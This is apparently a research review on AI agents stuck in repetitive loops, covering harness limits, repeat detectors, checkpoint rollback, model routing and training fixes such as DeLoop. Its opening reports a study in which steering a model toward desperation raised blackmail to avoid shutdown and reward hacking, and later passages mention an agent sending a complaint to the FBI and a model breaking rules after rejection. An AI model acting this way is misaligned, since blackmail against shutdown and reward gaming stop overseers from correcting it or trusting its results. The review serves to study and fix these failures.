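Jhaveri and colleagues cite much larger effects from Anthropic's 2026 research on emotion concepts. By their account, steering a model towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 percent in a test where blackmail could prevent its shutdown. The same steering raised the rate of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, from 5 to 70 percent. These results are the strongest evidence that a representation of desperation can affect actions as well as words.

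Jhaveri and colleagues argue that the steering left the model's goals and its understanding of the situation unchanged, but this is hard to establish. Adding desperation might make the model read the situation as more urgent, or continue the text as a story about a desperate character. In either case, the internal change would have caused the behavior, but imitation would still help explain why desperation leads to cheating.

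Steering can also produce activity that ordinary events rarely produce. Jhaveri and colleagues describe another study, in which researchers steered models along a direction associated with pain. Harmful choices rose from 0–4 percent to 25–75 percent of trials, while equally strong steering towards fear had no such effect. But when the context raised activity along the pain direction without steering, the model never made the harmful choice.

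### Whether the words add anything

Even if an internal state affects behavior, the despairing text could still strengthen it by staying in the context. Two results from Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that this influence has limits. When they asked Gemma an unrelated question about a refrigerator after a series of rejections, the judged frustration in its reply fell to almost zero, even though its despairing replies were still in the context. Its self-report remained negative, so the earlier conversation still had some influence. In an earlier test, they showed the model 32 examples of calm replies to complaints about failure. It produced more negative emotion, the opposite of what would happen if it simply copied the tone of its context.

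Soligo and colleagues had models finish a partly written despairing response, whereas the refrigerator question started a new turn on a new subject. An agent that keeps retrying the same repair is somewhere in between, because it starts a new response after each observation but stays on the same subject.

A fairly simple experiment could isolate the effect of the despairing language. Researchers would take a real history of failed repairs and rewrite the agent's comments, for example replacing "I am a disgrace" with "the edit failed", while keeping the actions, errors and code the same. Comparing how the agent continues from each version would show whether the language makes it more likely to repeat itself, cheat or give up.

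Until then, calm text is weak evidence that an agent is behaving well. Gemma's rule-breaking after rejection didn't depend on how frustrated it sounded, and the GPT-5 agent in Andon Labs' offices defended its imaginary script in a businesslike tone. Soligo and colleagues warn that in more capable models, training against emotional language could hide an internal problem without removing it. That would remove one of the few visible signs of trouble in a trajectory.

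## Detecting and interrupting a loop from outside the model

The harness runs every tool call, so it can record what an agent did without relying on the agent's own account. Ordinary software can use this record to stop a run, refuse a call, warn the model, restore earlier files or pass the task on, all without changing the model.

### Limits on turns, time and money

A turn limit ends a run after a set number of model calls. The harness only has to count calls, so the limit works against thrashing and spirals as well as exact repeats. But the count doesn't measure progress, so the limit can stop an agent that is one step away from a repair as well as one making the same edit for the fortieth time.

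The right limit also depends on the model. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models on 82 long engineering tasks with no limit on steps or time. GPT-5.4 solved 62.2 percent of the tasks and averaged 50.5 events (model calls and tool calls) per task. GLM-5.1 solved nearly as many, 59.8 percent, but averaged 324.8 events. A limit of 150 events is about three times GPT-5.4's average, but it would probably cut off many GLM-5.1 runs that would have succeeded.

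Time limits catch stalled commands, which turn limits miss because the turn counter stops rising while a command is waiting. Four times during these experiments, a command hung on a request for keyboard input. The commands had no time limit, so the researchers had to end them by hand.

A spending limit accounts for the growing cost of each turn. The model processes its whole context at every call, so if each turn adds 1,000 tokens and nothing shortens the history, it processes 465,000 input tokens over 30 turns and 1.83 million over 60. A loop that doubles the length of a run therefore roughly quadruples the input cost, before any discount for repeated text.

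### Agents with no effective limit

Popular agent frameworks include turn limits, but a limit helps only if it covers the whole cycle. Suppose a company allows the checkout agent 30 turns, and a separate program reviews the agent's patch and restarts the agent whenever the patch fails. Each run stops after 30 turns, but nothing limits the number of runs.

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that searches an agent's code for such gaps without running it:

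1. It converts code written for eight frameworks into a common description of loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to the history and limits.
2. It connects these parts in a graph and looks for cycles that can keep calling a model or tool, or keep adding to the history.
3. It discards any cycle that an effective limit covers. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.
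4. GPT-5.5 filters out likely false alarms, and people review the rest.

IAL-Scan searched 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, totaling more than 33 million lines of code, and found 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 reports, and reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common kinds were unlimited retries (17), unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14).

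One of the confirmed cases was in a virtual assistant from NVIDIA. If the model returned neither a tool call nor usable text, the program added a message asking for a real output and called the model again. If the model kept returning neither, the program would keep adding this message, and the history would grow each time.

The 47 projects make up 0.7 percent of the sample, but the true share could be higher. Hou and colleagues found seven cases that IAL-Scan had missed when they searched with OpenAI's Codex and with direct prompts to GPT-5.5. They ran these searches only on the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found candidates, so the number of cases it missed in other projects is unknown. The reviewers confirmed cases by reading the code, which shows that a run could continue without limit but not that one ever did.

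### Recognizing repeated calls

A repeat detector can act long before a turn limit does. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenHands flags an agent as stuck after four identical actions in a row with identical results.

If the checkout agent sends its miscopied edit four times in a row and gets "text not found" each time, the rule flags it at the fourth call. But if the agent runs the discount test after each failed edit, and the test always returns the same $60.00 error, the rule never applies because the agent never makes the same call twice in a row. After twenty calls, eighteen have repeated an earlier call and its result.

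A second rule could catch this alternation by comparing the last two calls and their results with the two before them. It would still miss an agent that makes a slightly different edit each time, like the GPT-4 agent that made 28 syntax errors.

Waiting until the fourth call gives the agent a chance to recover without help. If it repeats a failed call with probability 0.9 each time, as in the earlier example, about 27 percent of loops end before the fourth call. The rest would continue for another nine calls on average, so the rule prevents most of the wasted calls.

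A harness with access to reliable tests can compare test results instead of calls. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, each task had a hidden list of 5 to 12 checks in a fixed order. Whenever the agent submitted its work, it received a description of the first check that failed. The harness ended the run after five submissions in a row failed at the same check.

This rule can catch thrashing because it applies even if the agent rewrites the code differently each time. But it misses an agent that keeps breaking one check while fixing another, and it needs existing tests.

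### How interruption affected Qwen3-8B

Chen and colleagues tested several ways for a harness to respond to loops, using Qwen3-8B with a compressed history on CodeGym. In some, after a detector flagged the agent as stuck, the harness prompted the model to criticize its own work, gave it a reminder or ended the run. The duplicate blocker described earlier instead acted on every repeated call.

| Response | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
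|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 23,900 |
| Duplicate blocker | 46.7% | 25.3% | 24,900 |
| Reflection when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 24,100 |
| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 23,200 |
| Ending the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 21,600 |

The blocker's 46.7 percent includes calls that it refused, unlike the 5.7 percent given earlier, which counts only calls that actually ran.

Chen and colleagues separately measured whether the model itself had become less likely to propose repeat calls, which neither number shows. The share of tasks in which the model proposed a call it had already run was 71.3 percent with the blocker and 69.8 percent without it. These figures are higher than the loop rates partly because they include calls that might have returned something new.

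The blocker therefore didn't change what the model tried to do. It also saved no model computation, because the model still had to write each call before the harness could block it. Blocking is more useful when running the call would use a lot of resources or have consequences, such as sending an email to a customer.

The loop rate is a poor measure of responses that wait until the agent is stuck. A run counts as looping after a single exact repeat, so if the detector waits for repeats, a reminder could end every loop without lowering the rate. But reflection made little difference on other measures either. The agent took 14.6 steps per task with it and 15.0 without it, and solved about the same share of tasks.

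Chen and colleagues also tried making the model's output more random, since their agent normally chose the most probable token each time. The loop rate rose to 63.3 percent, so randomness didn't break these loops, although it can break simple repetition of sentences. The agent did solve 29.3 percent of the tasks. Each of these tests was a single run of 300 tasks, so a difference of a few percentage points in success rate could be due to chance.

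### False alarms

When the harness ended runs in which the agent seemed stuck, token use fell by about 10 percent, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 25.1 to 21.7 percent. Tokens used per solved task rose from 95,000 to about 100,000. If the drop in success wasn't chance, some of the stopped runs would have succeeded, and losing them cancelled out the savings.

A blocker can also stop useful calls. When Qwen3-8B had a compressed history, 29.9 percent of its repeated calls returned something new. A rule that compares only the calls would block all of these.

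This mistake could be serious for a coding agent. After the checkout agent edits the discount code, it should run the same test again. A blocker that recognizes only the command would return the old failure, and the agent might then change code that is now correct. Gao and colleagues' experiments with outdated test results showed that a model can break a correct program this way. A safer blocker would clear its list of past calls whenever the files change. OpenHands avoids the problem by waiting for the observation before applying its rule.

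Monitoring every action can do much more damage. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, a separate model blocked actions it classified as unsafe, and the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 solved fell from 62.2 to 34.1 percent. At least some of the blocks seem justified, since one stopped the agent from rewriting a file it had been told not to change. The monitor checked for unsafe actions rather than loops, but a loop detector that often interrupts ordinary work could have a similar effect.

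A false alarm that triggers a reminder only adds a sentence to the context, but one that stops the run can make the task fail. A harness can therefore use a sensitive detector for reminders and require stronger evidence before it ends a run.

### Restoring an earlier state

The results of Cheng and colleagues and of Sinha and colleagues suggest responding to a loop by removing the failed attempts from the context, so that the model continues from cleaner text. For a coding agent, this doesn't undo the edits made during those attempts.

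AgentRewind saves the agent's context and the files in its workspace before every model call. The agent has one tool to list these checkpoints and another to return to one of them. When it goes back, it writes a note about what it learned, such as which hypotheses were false. The harness restores the old context and files, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

With GPT-5.4, this raised the share of solved tasks from 62.2 to 87.8 percent. Zhuang and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time:

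| What happened to the failed attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Agent continued without going back | 62.2% |
| Context and files restored, note added | 87.8% |
| Context restored and note added, but files left as they were | 43.9% |
| Files restored and note added, but context left as it was | 65.9% |
| Context and files restored, but no note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context alone was worse than doing nothing. The model then had to work with file changes that were missing from its history. Restoring the files alone helped only slightly, which suggests that the failed attempt was still harmful when left in the context. Without the note, the agent lost the record of what it had tried and could make the same mistake again.

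This comes close to testing the short record suggested earlier, which leaves out the faulty reasoning. The note greatly improved the results, though Zhuang and colleagues didn't test which parts of it mattered.

They also made a more direct comparison, starting from 50 runs that had failed the same check five times in a row. They copied the context and files from each run and gave two agents the same chance to recover. A message told both agents about the repeated failure and asked for a different approach, but only one agent could return to a checkpoint. That agent solved the task in 15 of the 50 runs (30 percent), compared with 4 (8 percent) for the agent that had to continue from the failed state.

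Starting over completely is simpler, but the agent loses its good work too. In one task, agents using GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library and catalog a set of image files, including six that were deliberately faulty. The agents ran the catalog program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the faulty files.

The agent that continued tried to recreate the original files but couldn't reproduce their exact contents. Another agent started over with notes about its failures. Each restart restored the original files but erased its library repairs, and the agent never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. The agent with checkpoints returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept its repairs and completed the task.

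The benefit may be smaller on other work. Zhuang and colleagues built the 82-task benchmark themselves, and many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, the agent solved 83.1 percent with checkpoints and 78.7 percent without them, a difference of four tasks. It solved 70.8 percent when it started over with notes instead.

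The cost is also unclear. The harness reads the saved history from a log, so it doesn't have to repeat the earlier calls. But the agent could go back any number of times, and the paper compares the methods by number of events rather than by tokens or money.

AgentRewind restores only workspace files. It can't withdraw an email, cancel an order or reverse a change in an outside service. Returning the Vending-Bench agent to the morning of its first delivery would have removed its later alarms from its context, but in a real deployment it would not have withdrawn the complaint the agent had already sent to the FBI.

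### Trying again or using a stronger model

If a model keeps failing, the harness can give the task to a more capable one. This usually costs more, and sometimes the original model could have succeeded with another attempt. *CodeRescue* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how to choose between retrying and switching models after a single failure.

GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model, attempted about 27,300 programming problems. When it failed, the researchers tried three responses: having it revise its program using the error message, having it write a new program from a different plan, and sending the problem and the error to the larger GPT-5.4.

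They then trained a small model as a router, a program that chooses one of these responses for each failure. The router reads the problem, the test verdict and the error message, and gives each response a score s(a). It then subtracts a penalty for the cost c(a) and chooses the response with the highest value of

s(a) − λc(a)

where λ controls how much the cost matters. Suppose the router gives a new plan a score of 0.35 and the larger model 0.45, and their costs are $1.59 and $7.22 per thousand failures. With λ = 0, the router chooses the larger model. Above λ = 0.10 / 5.63, or about 0.018, it chooses the new plan. The team operating the agent can change λ to fit its budget without training the router again.

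These are the results on 360 failures that He and colleagues had kept out of the training data:

| Response | Failures solved | Cost per 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Always revise with the error message | 27.5% | $1.24 |
| Always write a new program from a different plan | 45.3% | $1.59 |
| Always use GPT-5.4 | 68.6% | $7.22 |
| Router with a limited budget | 71.7% | $2.56 |
| Router with no cost penalty | 81.7% | $5.51 |

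With a limited budget, the router solved slightly more failures than GPT-5.4 did, at 35 percent of the cost. It could do this because only the cheap model found a solution for 28 percent of the failures. Only GPT-5.4 found one for another 45 percent, and both could solve the other 27 percent.

A new plan also worked much better than revising the failed program. This fits the evidence on contextual drag, but the experiment didn't isolate that effect.

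The success rates are higher than a developer should expect in practice. The three shares add up to 100 percent, so the test set apparently contains only failures that at least one response had solved. GPT-5.4-nano failed on about 50 percent of all problems, and on about 30 percent none of the three responses worked, so roughly three in five failures had no successful response. If the router chose equally well on the remaining failures, it would solve about a third of all failures.

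The router also received information about each problem's source, difficulty and type, which a deployed agent might not have. He and colleagues tested only one decision after one failure, whereas an agent in a fix loop may have to make many. After several failures, a new plan from the same model may repeat a failed idea.

### When to stop and what to hand over

The router in He et al. always chose another attempt, even though stopping would have been the cheapest response to most of the original failures. A harness needs a rule for when to give up. On average, another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success times the value of success exceeds its cost.

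If another attempt costs 10 cents and a working repair is worth $2, the agent should continue only while its chance of success is above 5 percent. In the earlier example, the chance starts at 30 percent and falls by a third after each failure, so it is 5.9 percent on the fifth attempt and 4.0 percent on the sixth. The harness should therefore stop the agent after five failures, unless it can change something that improves the odds, such as the model or the information available.

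A team can estimate these chances from its own logs by checking how often runs recovered after a given number of failures. Each response needs its own estimate, because the same stuck run may have little chance of recovering if it continues but a much better one if it restarts from an earlier checkpoint.

When the harness stops a run, it should save the current files, the best earlier version and the full log. The current files may not be enough, because some agents reach a correct repair and then undo it. A person or stronger model could start from the earlier version instead of untangling the later edits.

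Whoever takes over also needs an accurate report of what the agent tried. The agent can write one, but the report may repeat the mistake that got the agent stuck. The harness can produce the factual part from its log. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests of starting over, ordinary software recorded the first failed check and its error message, how many checks had passed, which of those had later failed, and how many times in a row the same check had failed.

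For the checkout agent, a useful report could read: "The agent sent the same edit four times. Each time, the tool returned 'text not found' and left the file unchanged. The discount test still gives $60.00 instead of $54.00. The agent has not tested a version that ignores capital letters." A programmer could correct the edit and run the test within minutes.

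## Training models to break their own loops

The duplicate blocker stopped repeated calls from running, but Qwen3-8B kept proposing them. Instructions may not help either. In *Feedback That Backfires*, a small-model agent solved 42 percent of its tasks, and 31 percent of its failed actions were exact copies of an action that had already failed in the same run. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not reduce this share. Deleting the failed call only restored the context that had produced it. Several researchers have therefore tried training the model further.

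### Turning a loop into a training example

DeLoop, the training method that Chen and colleagues developed, takes its examples from the agent's own runs:

1. The agent works on training tasks with a compressed history.
2. Software finds each exact repeat. This is the action to avoid.
3. The software then looks further along the same run for the first action that is a different call and not itself a repeat. This is the action to prefer.
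4. It saves both actions with the history the agent had just before the repeat.
5. Training makes the model more likely to choose the preferred action over the repeat when it sees that history.

In the server-grid run, the agent found a server at row 3, column 0, but searched again from there without marking it. It marked the server later. Training on this pair, with the repeated search as the action to avoid and the marking as the action to prefer, teaches the model that it would have been better to mark the server than to search again.

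The method doesn't need correct answers or a judgment of whether the run succeeded. For Qwen3-8B, 82.6 percent of the 8,000 training pairs came from failed runs. But the preferred action isn't always a good one. In one pair, the preferred action is to stop searching and submit the answer 1, and the software never checks whether that answer is right.

Chen and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that made Gemma calmer. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

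L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

In this loss, x is the history before the repeat, y⁺ is the preferred action and y⁻ is the repeat. π(y|x) is the probability of action y after history x under the model being trained, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. β controls how far the model has to move from the copy to reduce the loss, and Chen and colleagues set it to 0.05.

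At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. In one training run, the average log-probability of the preferred actions fell from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the repeats fell from −40.6 to −132.6. The bracket for a pair with these changes is −7.1 + 92.0 = 84.9. Multiplying by 0.05 gives about 4.25, so the loss is about 0.014.

The training made repeats far less likely without making the preferred actions more likely. A test at 250 points where the agent had looped gave a similar result. The share of points at which the model repeated itself fell from 15.6 to 6.0 percent, but how often it chose the preferred action barely changed (20.8 and 19.2 percent). Instead, it ended the task with an answer at 24.0 percent of the points, up from 3.6 percent.

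### Results on CodeGym

Chen and colleagues trained each model on pairs from its own runs and then tested it on new CodeGym tasks with compressed histories:

| Model | Loop rate, before and after | Tasks solved, before and after | Steps per task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7%, 2.0% | 17.8%, 19.4% | 17.51, 5.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3%, 6.1% | 25.1%, 25.9% | 15.00, 4.67 |
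| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7%, 26.0% | 49.7%, 55.3% | 19.15, 14.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9%, 12.3% | 45.1%, 52.3% | 15.28, 8.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5%, 12.9% | 37.7%, 44.8% | 13.54, 8.82 |

Every model looped much less and took fewer steps. For Qwen3-8B, tokens per task fell by 47 percent, a reduction that the duplicate blocker couldn't achieve.

Shorter runs, which have fewer chances to loop, explain only part of the drop, because Qwen3-8B's loop rate also fell among runs of similar length. It fell from 33.2 to 13.1 percent in runs of 6 to 10 steps and from 69.1 to 29.2 percent in runs of 11 to 20 steps. The trained model still loops fairly often in longer runs.

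The training also made the model retry less when a retry was reasonable. At points where an earlier call had returned something different, the original model repeated the call in 51.7 percent of samples and the trained model in 36.1 percent. Over whole runs, repeats that returned something new fell from 10.6 to 5.8 percent of steps. Exact repeats fell much more, from 24.9 to 2.5 percent, so the model learned to distinguish the two kinds of repeat to some extent.

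### Whether fewer loops mean more solved tasks

After training, Qwen3-8B stopped looping almost entirely but solved almost no additional tasks. This suggests that it had looped mostly because it couldn't solve the task. On 164 of the 300 test tasks, the trained model answered within four steps on average. It succeeded in 30.1 percent of its runs on these tasks and averaged 2.7 steps. The original model had the same success rate but averaged 13.0 steps.

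The flat result could also hide two opposite effects. Avoiding loops may have helped on some tasks, while answering too early hurt on others. Some of Chen and colleagues' other training runs help to separate the loop rate from success:

| Training for Qwen3-8B | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% |
| DeLoop with a higher learning rate | 0.7% | 19.3% |
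| DeLoop with added pairs from other environments | 10.1% | 30.3% |
| Pairs from other environments only | 55.3% | 31.3% |

With the higher learning rate, the model almost never looped because it averaged only 1.60 steps per task, and it solved fewer tasks than before training. The pairs from other environments, which were household games and command-line tasks, raised success but left the CodeGym loop rate nearly unchanged. The model may have learned something more general from them about choosing its next action.

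The larger models gained about seven percentage points, recovering most of what they had lost to compression. Reducing loops was not enough to produce this gain. When Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B on the 8,000 pairs from Qwen3-8B, its loop rate fell to 9.3 percent, lower than after training on its own pairs, but it solved only 44.3 percent of the tasks, about the same as before training. The smaller model's choices may have been worse examples, or the larger set of pairs may have pushed the model to stop too early.

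Even allowing for chance, these results are a good reason not to judge a training method by its loop rate alone.

### What the pairs contribute

Training the model to imitate only the preferred actions is simpler, but it left 37.7 percent of Qwen3-8B's runs looping, and success fell to 21.3 percent. Imitation makes a better action more likely but doesn't directly make repeating an earlier one less likely.

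The preferred action matters too. When Chen and colleagues kept the repeats but replaced each preferred action with a random one from the same history, 41.9 percent of runs still looped. Training on pairs of randomly chosen actions, regardless of which were repeats, hadn't reduced looping by the end of training.

They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to take actions that earn more reward. Penalizing each repeated step lowered the loop rate to 15.0 percent, and the model solved 24.7 percent of tasks. A single reward for the whole run, based on whether it looped, left the rate at 47.3 percent. That reward doesn't identify which steps were wrong, so the model has much less to learn from.

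### Where loops remain

DeLoop can't create a preference pair from a run in which the agent never recovers. If the agent repeats the same call until the run reaches its limit, there is no later action to mark as preferred. The training data therefore lacks the longest-lasting loops, though the model may still learn to avoid them from milder cases.

Results outside CodeGym were mixed. Chen and colleagues tested the version of Qwen3-8B trained with added pairs in four other environments:

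| Environment | Loop rate, before and after | Tasks solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.2%, 27.6% | 37.3%, 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL | 79.0%, 73.5% | 43.9%, 45.5% |
| AppWorld | 73.7%, 40.9% | 7.0%, 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 96.5%, 83.5% | 3.5%, 1.5% |

In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, most runs still looped after training. Success fell slightly there and in AppWorld, the two environments that supplied no training pairs. The model solved so few of these tasks before training that the drops may mean little. Each environment has its own rule for detecting repeats, so the loop rates aren't directly comparable. On BrowseComp-Plus, a web research test with 830 questions, the loop rate fell from 22.4 to 1.2 percent with no loss of accuracy.

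Most of the DeLoop team works at Google, but the study measured loops in Gemini without training it. The study trained only Qwen and Llama models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it can't show how much the method would help a frontier model, whose developers may already have trained it against some of these failures.

### Training a model to start again

DeLoop trains the model to take a different next step and continue the run. Cheng and colleagues instead trained GPT-OSS-20B to abandon a failed draft entirely, because it had been one of the models most affected by contextual drag.

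The training set contained 80,000 examples built from mathematics problems, half with correct drafts and half with incorrect ones. Each incorrect draft was followed by a check that rejected it and a solution the model had written without seeing any draft. Each correct draft was followed by a check that accepted it and reused its answer. The training was meant to teach the model to start again only when the draft was wrong.

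With a failed draft in its context, the model scored 40.6 percent on AIME24 after training, up from 17.5 percent before. The original model scored 51.88 percent with no draft. Scores on three other competition sets rose by only 1.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised the four scores by 1.9 to 5.0 points.

After fine-tuning, accuracy with a correct draft in the context fell by 22 to 28 points on all four sets. On AIME24 it fell from 73.12 to 50.63 percent, about what the original model scored with no draft. So the trained model apparently got little benefit from correct drafts, even though half of its training examples demonstrated how to reuse them.

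This would be a serious problem for a coding agent, whose history usually mixes good and bad work. An agent that has found the right function but written a faulty edit should discard the edit and keep the diagnosis. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, each draft is either entirely acceptable or entirely useless, and they tested the method only on math problems without tools.

### Penalizing repeated observations

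*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent earns a reward for completing the task and loses one fortieth of that amount each time it receives an observation it has already seen in that run, so 20 repeats add up to a penalty of half the reward.

This rule checks only the observation, so it also covers the checkout agent's miscopied edit with a comment added, which exact matching misses. It can discourage some thrashing as well as exact repeats. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a household game moves back and forth between the fridge and the microwave without finishing its task.

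To measure the effect, Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, with identical settings except for the penalty. After 100 training steps, they tested both in ALFWorld scenes that neither had seen:

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that returned an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Runs in which the agent found the object it needed | 64.8% | 85.9% |
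| Invalid actions after the first, per run | 10.12 | 5.09 |
| Valid action immediately after an invalid one | 50.8% | 64.2% |

The agent with the penalty also completed more tasks. Unlike DeLoop, this training rewards success directly, so the model can learn the task while learning to avoid repetition. That may explain why a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved so much while Qwen3-8B did not.

With longer training, the agent repeated an action or observation in 11.53 percent of its ALFWorld steps, compared with 45.31 percent for an agent trained by another method, GiGPO. In the WebShop environment, repetition fell only from 43.25 to 40.83 percent, but the new agent succeeded in 78.3 percent of tasks, compared with a published 65.0 percent for GiGPO. Less repetition therefore probably accounts for little of that gain, and the two methods differ in other ways besides the penalty.

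A coding agent would need a more careful rule. Suppose it tries a new edit and reruns the discount test, which fails with the same $60.00 error. The result rules out that edit, but the penalty would still apply, and Chen and colleagues' rule would count the test as a repeat. Training on either signal could discourage the agent from testing its work. As with the duplicate blocker, a safer rule would reset whenever the files change.

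### When training causes repetition

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more repetitive. *RAGEN* (2025) trained agents on several games, including Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that takes many turns, and a one-turn game of choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. Performance improved at first and then collapsed. In the choice game, the agents first reasoned in varied ways about what the options might mean, but later wrote much the same reasoning each time. *RAGEN* calls this an "Echo Trap" and suggests that training strengthened shortcuts that earned rewards early on, while suppressing exploration.

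The collapse also happened with PPO, but later than with GRPO. Both are common reinforcement-learning methods. PPO trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect, which probably gives the agent a steadier signal.

An Echo Trap differs from an exact-repeat loop because the agent may write similar reasoning in different runs without repeating a call within any of them. But a model whose reasoning has lost its variety could have fewer alternatives to try when its usual approach fails.

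Partial credit can reward repetition more directly. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models that earn points for intermediate steps often restate early steps that reliably score. In the paper's example, a correct answer earns 1 point and a particular near miss earns 0.6, but a model that repeats itself without reaching the correct answer loses 0.3. The penalty works only if the grader can detect the repetition and has the correct answer. A wrong answer key can instead encourage repetition, as in Claude Opus 4.6's answer thrashing.
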